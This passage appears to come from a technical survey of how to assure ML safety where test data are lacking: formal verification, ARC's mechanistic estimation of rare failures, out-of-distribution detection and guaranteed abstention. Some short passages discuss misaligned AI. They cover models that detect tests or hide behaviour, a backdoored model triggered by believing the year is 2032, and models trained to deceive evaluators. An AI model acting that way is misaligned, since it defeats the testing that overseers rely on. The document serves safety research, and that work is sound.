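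For regions without data, though, the most serious difficulty is describing the input set. No box of pixel values contains all snowy scenes and nothing else. Suppose the company starts with a photo of a pedestrian on a clear street and lets every pixel take any value between its current value and white. The box contains pictures of that street in snow, but also a completely white picture, in which nobody could see a pedestrian. A model that brakes for every picture in the box has to brake for the white one too. A smaller box would exclude the white picture, but also most of the snowy ones.

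One way around this is to describe the set with a network that generates images. In another competition benchmark, a generator takes a distance and four other numbers and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance ahead. Another network then estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs, and can check whether the estimate is close to the distance for every input in a small box. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of these 21 problems, proving the property in 8 and finding counterexamples in 12.

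A company could do the same with a generator of snowy scenes. The proof would cover every picture the generator can produce from the stated inputs, far more than a test of 300 photos would. But it would not cover real snowy scenes that the generator cannot reproduce. The company would also need pictures of snow to train the generator, so the proof would no longer be about a region for which it has no data.

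The safeNLP benchmark applies this kind of proof to text. A language model converts a sentence and several paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers, and the benchmark draws the smallest box that contains them all. A small classifier then has to give the same answer everywhere in the box. The verifier α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems, proving the property in 418 and finding counterexamples in 662. The proofs cover only the classifier, which has about 4,000 weights, not the much larger language model that produced the numbers. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

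### Towards guaranteed safe AI

The proofs about ACAS Xu also cover only the network's advice. They do not show that aircraft following it will avoid each other. Proving that would require a mathematical description of how aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues suggested this as a next step. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for AI systems in general, at least for those that could cause great harm.

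Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in such systems. Their reasons include hidden behaviour that tests cannot find, models that can detect a test, and inputs in use that differ from the tested ones. They expect this last problem to grow, partly because powerful AI will itself create new situations. They also note that users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

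The paper slightly overstates what tests can establish when it claims that, after a million miles without an intervention, a driverless car's failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The zero-failure bound gives a 95% upper limit of about three per million miles. A car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure.

The proposal has three components:

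- The *world model* is a mathematical description of what happens in the world when the AI system produces a given output.
- The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Consider a car that can detect a pedestrian standing 60 metres away. The specification is that the car must stop before it reaches the pedestrian. The world model is the physics of braking, in which a car that travels at speed v needs a distance of

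v²/(2μg),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ describes the grip of the road. Suppose the model allows any μ from 0.8, for dry asphalt, down to 0.1, for ice. At 50 km/h, the car needs about 12 metres on the dry road and 98 metres on the ice, so the specification fails. At 39 km/h or less, the car stops within 60 metres for every value of μ, if we ignore reaction time. This proof covers icy roads even if the company has never recorded one.

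The proof extends to icy roads because the same physics governs braking on icy and dry roads. It also makes its assumptions visible. One concerns friction, since wet ice can have a μ below 0.1. Another is that the car detects the pedestrian at 60 metres. The physics of braking does not show whether the camera model does this in snow, which is the question the company started with.

Dalrymple and colleagues think it may be possible to specify safety for a whole car even when nobody can define correct behaviour for its camera model. Their design for a driverless car includes models of weather, roads and other road users, and a simpler backup system that takes over when the models' assumptions no longer hold. Because people's behaviour is hard to predict, they suggest a world model that allows a range of human behaviour without assigning probabilities. The verifier has to prove safety for every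 behaviour in that range. A wider range makes the proof more trustworthy but may leave the car unable to do anything except stand still.

They also rank verification methods from 0 to 10. A standard set of tests is at level 2, automated red-teaming at level 4, and a proved upper limit on the probability of failure at level 9. They consider levels 8 to 10 necessary for strong guarantees.

### Small examples and AI-written verifiers

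The 2026 competition included small systems with all three components. One is a controller for a simulated drone. The world model is a network that approximates how the drone moves, and the specification is that an energy-like quantity must keep shrinking so that the drone settles down. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 problems, proving the specification in 68 and finding counterexamples in 12. The combined network has just 275 weights. Each proof is about the approximate drone, so it applies to a real one only as far as the approximation is accurate.

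For the control systems in the table above, the input set is also the entire range of states that the system is allowed to be in. Ladner and colleagues contrast this with most other benchmarks, which use small regions around data points. A proof over the entire range covers all the regions without data, but only for systems whose state can be described by two to six numbers.

Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI will do much of the work of writing proofs and specifications. There is some evidence for this from verifiers. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built the verifier Vibecheck in two months using the AI programming tool Claude Code. It came second in the 2026 competition, solving 3,108 problems, and none of its results in the main part counted as incorrect. But most criticism of the proposal concerns its world models, which building verifiers faster does not improve.

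### Can anyone write the world model?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that formal verification derives its guarantees from completely specified rules and symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules. Even if they did, a verifier would need accurate data about the world's initial state, which would be very hard to get. Dickson adds that engineers have known about these limits for decades and finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification for AI have mostly dismissed them. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who specialise in the assurance of critical software, also consider formal verification for AI speculative and would rather surround AI components with simpler guards.

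Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection and give three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps according to the model will do so in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an ε of one in a million, a system that takes 10,000 steps has at least a 99% chance of staying safe. With an ε of one in 10,000, the guarantee drops to 37%. A useful guarantee therefore requires a very small ε, and the developers have to justify that number. If they estimate it by comparing the model's predictions with observations, they are relying on sampling again, and the estimate applies only to conditions like those they observed.

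Their second reply is that the most worrying AI systems would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which would be possible only if the world were predictable enough to model. This is less convincing, because an AI system needs only one working plan to do harm and can adjust it along the way, while a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do, using a model that people can check.

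The third reply is the strongest. Every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and outside experts can challenge them. The company's held-out test also relied on the assumption that snow didn't matter, but nobody had to write it down. A stated assumption can still be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves mention formally verified systems that attackers broke by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover.

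The objection is more serious for some specifications than for others. One example is a proposed system that screens orders for synthetic DNA and rejects sequences that could harm people. To prove that an accepted sequence is harmless, one would need a model of how molecules cause disease. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says the biology that such proposals require is something like a thousand years of progress away. The speaker supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider this a substitute for AI safety work, and thinks that developers who offered such software in place of generally capable AI could not compete.

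Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a more modest system, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the proof requires no biology beyond the list and could be feasible much sooner. The proof would not cover a dangerous sequence that nobody has thought to list.

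## Estimating behaviour from a model's weights

A proof has to hold for every input in the stated set, which makes it very hard to obtain for a large model and a wide set. Random sampling is much easier but reveals little about failures too rare to turn up in the sample. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on the theory of AI safety, is trying to develop a method that uses a model's weights to estimate how often the model fails, without proving anything about every input or needing to see a failure first.

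The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose that a model causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once. Each holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

A tester can estimate the three separate probabilities from roughly 3 million samples, but would need about 10¹⁸ to see a single catastrophe. (These are rough figures. A condition with a probability of one in a million has a 37% chance of not appearing in a million samples.)

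This method needs fewer samples only if the three conditions are independent. Suppose the second and third conditions both held in one in 1,000 of the cases where the first did. The probability of a catastrophe would then be 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate, and 3 million samples would almost certainly not reveal the mistake. The evidence for independence therefore has to come from the model's internal structure.

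### What makes an estimate mechanistic

*Mechanistic estimation* means estimating a model's average behaviour by deduction from its weights, without assuming that unseen inputs behave like sampled ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) names this assumption as the one to avoid.

Consider a model that takes a string of n zeros and ones and outputs a number. A rough analysis of its weights suggests that the average output is 0. Someone then runs it on 100 random strings and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator credits only the 100 strings it has seen and keeps its estimate of 0 for the rest, which gives

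100/2ⁿ.

For strings of 20 digits, this is about 0.0001. If the model always outputs 1, the mechanistic estimate is badly wrong. ARC believes that a short explanation of why the output is 1 always exists in such a case, and that the estimator should answer 1 only once it has that explanation.

Although 100 random strings are good evidence about other strings drawn in the same way, the rule is meant for models that behave differently on kinds of input nobody has tested. In the braking example, a sampler gives the same estimate for System A, which always brakes, and System B, which brakes except in snow. To tell them apart, a mechanistic estimator would have to find the part of B that responds to snow.

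The rule also applies inside the model. If two units were active together on 100 sampled inputs, the estimator may not use that as evidence that they usually are. It may still run the model on some inputs, even randomly chosen ones, as long as it does not generalize from the results to other inputs.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that a mechanistic method with a suitable explanation of the model's structure can estimate an average at least as well as random sampling, using about the same amount of computation.

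To state it more precisely, let M be a model with weights θ that takes two inputs: a context c and a random input x. The estimator G receives the weights, the explanation π, the context and a tolerance ε. The principle claims that every architecture has a mechanistic estimator G, and every set of weights an explanation π no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights, such that for every ε:

- G runs in a time of at most a constant × (1/ε²) × the time of one model run.
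- G's squared error meets the condition E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].

Here E_c and E_x are averages over random contexts and inputs, and Var_x is the variance over inputs. A sampler achieves the same error with 1/ε² runs. If ε is 0.01, for example, G may use about as much time as 10,000 runs, and its average squared error must be at most 1/10,000 of the variance. The context is included because otherwise the explanation could contain the right answer and G could copy it.

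ARC supports the conjecture with the example of a circuit that turns 100 binary digits into a 0 or a 1. A crude analysis suggests an average output of 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49. About 10,000 samples would be enough to detect the difference. It is too large to be chance, so something in the circuit must cause it. Perhaps only the first ten digits matter, and about 49% of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. The explanation then only has to include the fact that the other 90 digits are irrelevant, because the estimator can check the 1,024 combinations itself.

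An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so a second version of the principle requires a program that builds the explanation during training and takes about as long as the training itself. ARC would consider doubling the total running time a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe.

One good reason not to rely on the finished weights alone is that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its outputs. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by recording structure as training creates it.

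### Passing a distribution through the layers

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) explains how an estimate could work in practice. Instead of running the network on individual inputs, a program passes a description of the whole input distribution from layer to layer. The simplest description is a *Gaussian distribution*, a bell curve in many dimensions. It is fixed by the mean of each value and the *covariance* of each pair, which measures how strongly two values rise and fall together. The calculation has four steps:

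1. Start with the means μ and the covariances Σ of the inputs.
2. For the weighted sums in the next layer, with weights W, calculate the means Wμ and the covariances WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. Calculate the means and covariances after ReLU has replaced the negative sums with zero. The values no longer follow a bell curve, but carry on as if they followed the one with these means and covariances.
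4. Repeat for every layer, and read off the average output or the probability of a failure.

The toy network with one free weight has the output h₁ + w × h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then x₁ − x₂ has mean 0 and variance 2, so h₁ averages about 0.56. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 has mean −1 and variance 2, so h₂ averages about 0.20. We can therefore calculate, without running the network, that its average output is about 0.56 + 0.20w, which is about 0.76 for w = 1 and 10.5 for w = 50.

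The result is exact because there is only one hidden layer. In deeper networks, the third step introduces errors, which can be large. ARC gives the example of a layer that calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of the input and passes on both the input and the answer. The next layer repeats the calculation and checks whether the two answers agree. They always do, but by then the method has lost the information that both answers came from the same calculation, so it treats them as unrelated coin tosses and estimates that they agree half the time.

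Describing the distribution in more detail reduces some errors. *Cumulants* are a series of statistics that begins with means and covariances. Cumulants of third order and higher are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far the actual distribution is from Gaussian. *Cumulant propagation* follows the same steps but tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K. A higher K usually gives a better estimate but takes more computation.

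### Rare outputs of small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) compares several ways of estimating very small probabilities in trained models. Wu and Hilton used three small transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of random English words or computer code, in which each token was drawn independently. They estimated the probability that a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next.

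Wu and Hilton first ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution to measure how common each token was. They then selected 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only about 65,000 model runs, so direct sampling would nearly always have found no instances of the chosen token.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which favours inputs that make the token more likely and then corrects the estimate for that bias. The other two used *activation extrapolation*, which fits a distribution to the model's internal signals or output scores and uses it to estimate how often the model would produce the token. The better of these two splits the signals from each input into two parts and assumes the parts are independent, so the first part from any input can be combined with the second part from any other. With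 65,000 inputs, this gives about 4 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share that would produce the token.

Both importance sampling methods did better than both kinds of activation extrapolation. Of the two extrapolation methods, the splitting method still clearly outperformed direct sampling, but the simpler one, which fitted a bell curve, was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton corrected each method's estimates with a formula fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities they knew. A developer who wants to estimate an unknown risk would not have this information.

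The splitting method isn't fully mechanistic either, since it assumes that the sampled parts are representative. It also analyses only the model's last layer. But it can detect a risk without finding any input that triggers it, which importance sampling cannot do.

Wu and Hilton illustrate why this could matter with SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into 256 seemingly random binary digits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, so importance sampling would fail. But anyone who knows how the function works can treat its output as random and estimate the probability of that output as 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

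### Results on random networks

ARC then turned to simpler problems without any learned structure. One is estimating the probability that a random direction lies within 90 degrees of each of k other random directions. A first estimate is 1/2ᵏ, which must be corrected for the angles between the k directions. ARC reported in 2025 that it had a mechanistic method competitive with sampling. The method approximates the combined condition with a polynomial and adds one direction at a time. ARC said the approach also worked for random logical formulas and for the *permanent* of a random matrix, a sum of products of its entries, but it had not yet published the details.

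The most developed result concerns *multilayer perceptrons*, plain networks in which every unit in a layer receives signals from every unit in the layer before. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated the average output of such networks when their weights are random and their inputs follow a bell curve. (This Wu is Wilson Wu, while Wu and Hilton's paper is by Gabriel Wu.)

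They prove that, for a fixed number of layers with n units each, cumulant propagation can reach a squared error of order ε² in a time of order

n/ε²,

where sampling takes a time of order n²/ε². The advantage therefore grows with the width of the network. The proof assumes a sufficiently small ε and units that apply a polynomial instead of ReLU. It also averages the error over random networks, so unlike a verifier's bound, it guarantees nothing about one particular network.

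In experiments with ReLU networks 256 units wide, the best versions of the algorithms outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithms were often slower than sampling, which the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes to the lack of any serious attempt to optimise them.

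Wu and colleagues also estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold. Their method used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, which that many samples would almost certainly miss, the typical error was below 30%. The method outperformed every alternative they tried until the probability was almost as low as one in 57 million.

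This is much stronger evidence for ARC's approach than the earlier language model experiments, but random networks do nothing useful. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a public contest ARC has started to find better algorithms for these networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes in its later rounds.

### Trained networks

Cumulant propagation works well on random networks because the signals in each layer stay close to a bell curve, so the first few cumulants describe them well. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and there are far too many higher-order cumulants to track them all. The explanation π would have to specify which ones matter.

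ARC compares its plan to a mathematical proof by induction. The first case is a random network, since every network starts out random. The step still missing is a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the last set of weights, but it had not fully solved even this case.

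In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) said that ARC had not shown that the matching sampling principle holds for realistic transformers. A year later, ARC still described the work on identifying structure as half-baked, because it did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. It added that continued failure to find good simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

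If mechanistic estimation worked for trained networks, developers could use it for training as well as testing. They could adjust the weights to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe, even if none had occurred in training. Wu and colleagues tried this kind of training on a harmless task, in which a small network learned to imitate a larger random one using only mechanistic estimates of the error. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

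### The choice of inputs

All these methods estimate an average over a specified input distribution. They remove the need to find a failure by sampling, but someone still has to decide which inputs matter.

The choice of input distribution strongly affects the result for the toy network. If x₁ and x₂ are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, as in its data, the average output is 1/12 for every value of w. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is (1 + w)/6. Both calculations are exact and use the weights, but only the second would reveal a w of 50. Similarly, a perfect estimate of the braking model's failure rate over scenes without snow would be the same for Systems A and B.

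Mechanistic estimation could still help a lot, because the distribution would need to contain only a little snow. Suppose the company can describe a distribution in which one scene in a million is snowy, with the same mix of snowy scenes as in Norway. If 20% of scenes in use are snowy, snow is 200,000 times as common in use as in that distribution. A failure probability of 10⁻¹² under the distribution would then imply a failure probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ in use. A random test would need about 3 trillion scenes without a failure to support the same claim.

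Using a very broad distribution only works if failures are extremely rare across all of it. Such a distribution would include many strange images, and the model might fail on one in 1,000 of them. Failures in snow could add at most one in a million to that figure, which is too little to notice. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to include any input the model might encounter, but they note that this requires a definition of catastrophe so strict that a model could never satisfy it by accident. Failing to brake doesn't fit that definition, because a model could do it by accident.

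Hilton illustrates the approach with a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers would struggle to write convincing news from 2032, and a capable model might notice their mistakes. Instead, they could describe a distribution of news articles in which the president's name and other details vary at random, so that a few combinations would convince the model that it is 2032. An estimator might find three units that together trigger the bad behaviour and estimate how often all three are active at once, even if nobody can find an article that activates them all.

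An audience member asked how testers would find a distribution that contains the trigger. Hilton answered that they could randomise enough details, which helps if they have a rough idea of the trigger. ARC acknowledges that the problem remains in other cases. A model might have advance information about a particular input it will receive, one that offers a good opportunity to do harm. If the testers neither know about that input nor have a way to generate it, they cannot tell whether the model will act on it. A uniform distribution over all possible inputs would include it, but most of the catastrophic inputs in that distribution might be completely unrealistic.

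### Distributions known only from data

Nobody can write a formula for the questions people ask a chatbot or the scenes on Norwegian roads, so developers have only examples. ARC accepts that analysing a model's weights cannot show how often people ask for homework help, and that this has to come from data. It considers sampling acceptable for these inputs because the outside world, unlike the model, has not been shaped by training to look good to people and possibly to deceive them.

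ARC proposes assuming a general form for the input distribution, using the data to fill in the details, and then calculating the model's behaviour mechanistically. For example, suppose a sensor reading follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a system fails whenever the reading exceeds 4. If 100 readings have an average of 0, the estimated failure rate is about 3 in 100,000. The true mean could easily be 0.2 higher or lower, which would put the rate between about 1 and 7 in 100,000. Counting failures among the 100 readings would almost certainly give an estimate of zero.

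But the data contain no readings near 4, so the estimate there comes from assuming a bell curve. If the readings sometimes jump to 5 in a snowstorm, and there was no snowstorm while the company collected its data, the estimate could be far too low. ARC says it has spent very little time on real-world distributions, although it now sees them as a set of well-defined technical questions.

### Criticism from a former ARC researcher

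In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025) explains why he became very sceptical of the programme after working on it from October 2023 to January 2025. One of his main objections concerns learned facts that have no deeper explanation. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because its training text contained that phrase, and anyone explaining the model has to accept this as a given. But if they can accept such facts, they might also accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as a given, and so miss dangerous behaviour.

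One way to avoid the problem is to let another neural network generate the inputs, so that the distribution has an exact mathematical definition. In the discussion under Matolcsi's post, one participant points out that this doesn't remove the problem, because the generator also learned from real data and ARC would have to explain the generator's behaviour as well.

A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the organisation now has a clearer position. Explanations may assume simple facts about the data, but must derive from them everything the model computes. "The model always behaves well" would not qualify as a simple fact, because it is about as complicated as the model itself. This is a reasonable distinction, but it makes the task more ambitious, and ARC has not yet shown that it can explain any realistic trained network this way.

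The reply does make the programme easier to test. For a network that plays chess against a known opponent, ARC should be able to calculate how much losing the queen reduces the network's chance of winning, and the result should be more accurate than an estimate from playing out a number of games. The rules of chess are fully specified, so missing facts about the outside world could not explain a failure.

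## Recognising unfamiliar inputs and restricting use

If a company cannot find out how its braking model behaves in snow, it can instead prevent the model from acting alone in those conditions. The car could slow down and hand control to the driver when it starts snowing, or the company could sell the car only in countries without snow. But either the car or the company has to recognise the conditions in which the model shouldn't be trusted, and each restriction makes the product less useful.

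### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An *out-of-distribution detector* gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it looks and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Developers often set the threshold on familiar data, for instance so that 95% of familiar inputs pass without an alarm. Most detectors rely on one of these scores:

- Low *confidence* in the model's likeliest answer counts as a sign of an unfamiliar input.
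- *Distance in feature space* compares features, the numbers a network computes from an input just before it picks an answer. The detector measures how far they lie from the features of the training inputs.
- *Density* comes from a separate model that learns how probable different inputs are under the training distribution. The detector flags the improbable ones.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that none of these scores measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. In one experiment, they trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. A standard distance score picked out the dogs barely better than chance, reaching 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The network's training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so its features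 for the two were much the same.

Confidence has a different weakness, because it concerns which of the known answers is right. It can be low for a familiar input, such as a photo that contains several objects, and very high for an input far from the data. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with thresholds that let 95% of familiar photos pass. With scores based on confidence, more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures also passed on average. These scores did no better than chance on one group of unfamiliar pictures, which showed striped textures.

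Showing the model some unfamiliar examples during training helps only if later ones resemble them. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Another common method trains the model to be unsure about a large set of unfamiliar pictures. This improved detection on most of their benchmarks but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar pictures.

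Some detection methods train several models and flag inputs on which the models disagree. With more training data, the models tend to agree more, even on inputs that are still unfamiliar. Larger models trained on more data learn more of the features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs, but the improvement is slow. In one study, even the best possible detector using the largest model's features would have had an error of over 5% on a difficult set of photos.

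A good braking model should react to a pedestrian in the same way in any weather, so its features should hardly change when it snows. But the closer training comes to this goal, the less useful those features are for detecting snow. Li and colleagues therefore want developers to decide whether a model should handle a given change or flag it. A missing alarm does no harm if the model handles the change, but it is weak evidence that the model will do so.

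### Density models

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that density models often assign higher probabilities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. This happens even though density models seem better suited to the task, because they learn what familiar inputs look like and not just how to tell one class from another. The table gives the average number of binary digits per pixel value that a model needs to encode an image. A lower number means that the model assigns the image a higher probability.

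| Training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

The images of animals and vehicles consist of 3,072 values each, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 binary digits. The model therefore gives a typical image of a house number a density about 2^3,300 times that of a typical image of the kind it was trained on. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with three types of density model. However, a model trained on house numbers gave them a higher density than it gave to animals and vehicles.

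According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), the problem occurs particularly when the foreign images are "simpler" than the training images. To see how this can happen, suppose each of an image's 3,072 values independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The image with the highest density is all zeros, a uniform grey. Its density is about e^1,536 times that of a typical draw, yet practically no draw will look like it. A street smoothed over by snow may also be simpler than the same street in summer, and a density model could then rate it as more familiar.

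Even a perfect model of the familiar distribution is not enough to determine whether an input is probably foreign, because that also depends on the input's density under the foreign distribution. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar readings follow a bell curve around 0 and foreign ones a bell curve around 2, both with variance 1. Readings of 2 and −2 have the same density under the familiar distribution, so a detector that uses only that distribution has to treat them alike. But a reading of 2 is about 7 times as probable under the foreign distribution as under the familiar one, while a reading of −2 is only about 1/400 as probable.

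### When a detector can be learned

Better methods cannot remove all of these problems. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, consider detectors that are trained only on familiar data and then applied to a mixture of familiar and foreign inputs. They call detection learnable if a single training method, given enough familiar data, can produce a detector that performs as close as desired to the best available one for every allowed mixture.

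They prove that detection is not learnable if every mixture is allowed, because familiar and foreign inputs may overlap. Suppose the company's recordings include some blurred scenes. In one country, blur comes only from ordinary rain, so the best detector lets blurred scenes pass. In another, most blurred scenes come from a camera fault that never occurred during recording, so the best detector flags them. The recordings are the same in both cases, so the method produces the same detector for both.

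Fang and colleagues prove that, for detectors built from standard neural networks, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. If the number is finite, a large enough sample will contain practically every familiar input, and the detector can flag anything else. This is little help with a camera that can produce 2^1,000,000 different images, because the sample would be too large to collect.

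Their results are more favourable when there are only finitely many familiar distributions, and when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that developers should design detectors for particular situations and not expect one to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach more optimistic conclusions by relaxing the definition of learnability. *Uniform* learnability requires a single sample size that is enough in every case, whereas *non-uniform* learnability lets the necessary size depend on the case. Several of the negative results become positive under the non-uniform definition. But a developer who doesn't know which case applies won't know whether the sample is large enough.

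### Abstaining with a guarantee

A system that is allowed to abstain can have a guarantee for any deployment distribution, provided that its developer has a sample of unlabelled inputs from that distribution. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove this for the following method:

1. Train a model h on the labelled training examples.
2. Search the same family of models for another that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on many of the deployment examples.
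3. Abstain on all inputs where the two disagree.
4. Repeat the search on the remaining inputs, and stop when no model disagrees with h on more than a small share ε of the deployment examples.

This search is meant to find pairs like systems A and B, which differ only in snow. If the company has trained one of them, the search can find the other, and the car then abstains in snow without anyone having to know which system is right.

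The guarantee follows from the assumption that some model in the family gives the right answer to every input. That model agrees with h on all the training examples. If h were wrong on more than ε of the deployment examples it still accepts, the search would have found that model and continued.

For new inputs, the result is a little weaker. With n training examples, n unlabelled deployment examples and a probability of at least 1 − δ, the system abstains on at most a share ε* of inputs from the training distribution and wrongly answers at most 2ε* of the inputs in deployment, where

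ε* = √(8d × ln(2n)/n) + 8 × ln(16/δ)/n.

Here d is the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible the family of models is. If d is 10 and n is one million, ε* is about 3.4% at 95% confidence, so up to 6.8% of inputs could get a wrong answer. Lowering ε* to 0.1% would take about 1.8 billion examples of each kind, and modern networks have a VC dimension far above 10. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method's error can shrink faster than √(d/n).

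The share of deployment inputs the system refuses is at most ε* plus the distance between the two distributions. If Norwegian traffic is 20% snowy and otherwise like the recordings, this limit is about 23%. If the distributions do not overlap, the limit is 100%, and the system may refuse every input.

The method needs the unlabelled examples because an attacker may exploit a single mistake repeatedly. A spammer who finds one image that a filter misclassifies can send it thousands of times. Each copy may look ordinary, but a cluster of them in the deployment sample is suspicious. Because it needs these examples, the method can't help a braking system with conditions that nobody has filmed. The braking company would need pictures of Norwegian snow, although nobody would have to label them with the right decision.

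A program can also refuse inputs from some groups of people more often than others. Goldwasser and colleagues mention commercial programs that infer a person's gender from a photo and are very inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because of their training data. A program that abstained on those faces would make fewer errors but would still serve dark-skinned people badly. In such cases, Goldwasser and colleagues recommend collecting more varied data or not using machine learning at all.

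### Accepting or rejecting a whole deployment

Finding the models in that search can take an impractical amount of computation. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, propose a coarser alternative, in which a program either rejects the deployment as a whole or returns a model for it. With high probability, a model it returns has low error in deployment. If the deployment and training distributions are the same, the program must also, with high probability, return a model.

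One version compares *moments*, which are averages of products of the input values and include means and covariances. If the deployment inputs' moments are close to those of the training distribution up to a certain order, a polynomial that fits the training answers well will also fit the deployment answers, so the program uses that polynomial as its model. Otherwise, it rejects the deployment inputs.

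The method assumes nothing about the distribution of deployment inputs, but its efficient versions need the training inputs to follow a simple known distribution, such as a bell curve, and camera images don't follow one. For some families of models, the running time must grow exponentially with the number of input values. If no single model does well on both the training and deployment distributions, the joint-error term λ from the distance bounds reappears, and the paper proves that no program of this kind can avoid it.

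The program can reject a very large share of inputs. It only has to accept when the two distributions match, so it may reject all of Norway over a harmless difference in the colour of the houses. The cars then could not drive in the 80% of scenes without snow either.

In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that abstaining on individual inputs and accepting or rejecting all inputs at once are equally hard, up to a reasonable factor in computing time, if nothing is known about either distribution. A program that rejects a deployment has detected at least a slight difference from the training distribution. One can run the program again on smaller and smaller parts of the input space to find the regions where nearly all inputs come from deployment rather than training, and abstain only there.

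Efficient abstention was already known to be at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory, even for *halfspaces*, models that answer yes when a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold. The equivalence implies that the same is true of rejecting whole deployments. As in testing, choosing inputs can help where random examples are not enough. If the learner may ask for the right answers to inputs of its choice before deployment, the difficulty disappears for halfspaces.

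### Operational design domains

An older way for engineers to restrict a system is to decide in advance where people may use it. An *operational design domain* is the declared set of conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as motorways by day at temperatures above 5°C. Outside those conditions, the system has to switch itself off or hand over to a person. A company that excludes snow from a self-driving car's domain no longer has to show that its model works in snow, but it still has to ensure that the car detects when it has left the domain.

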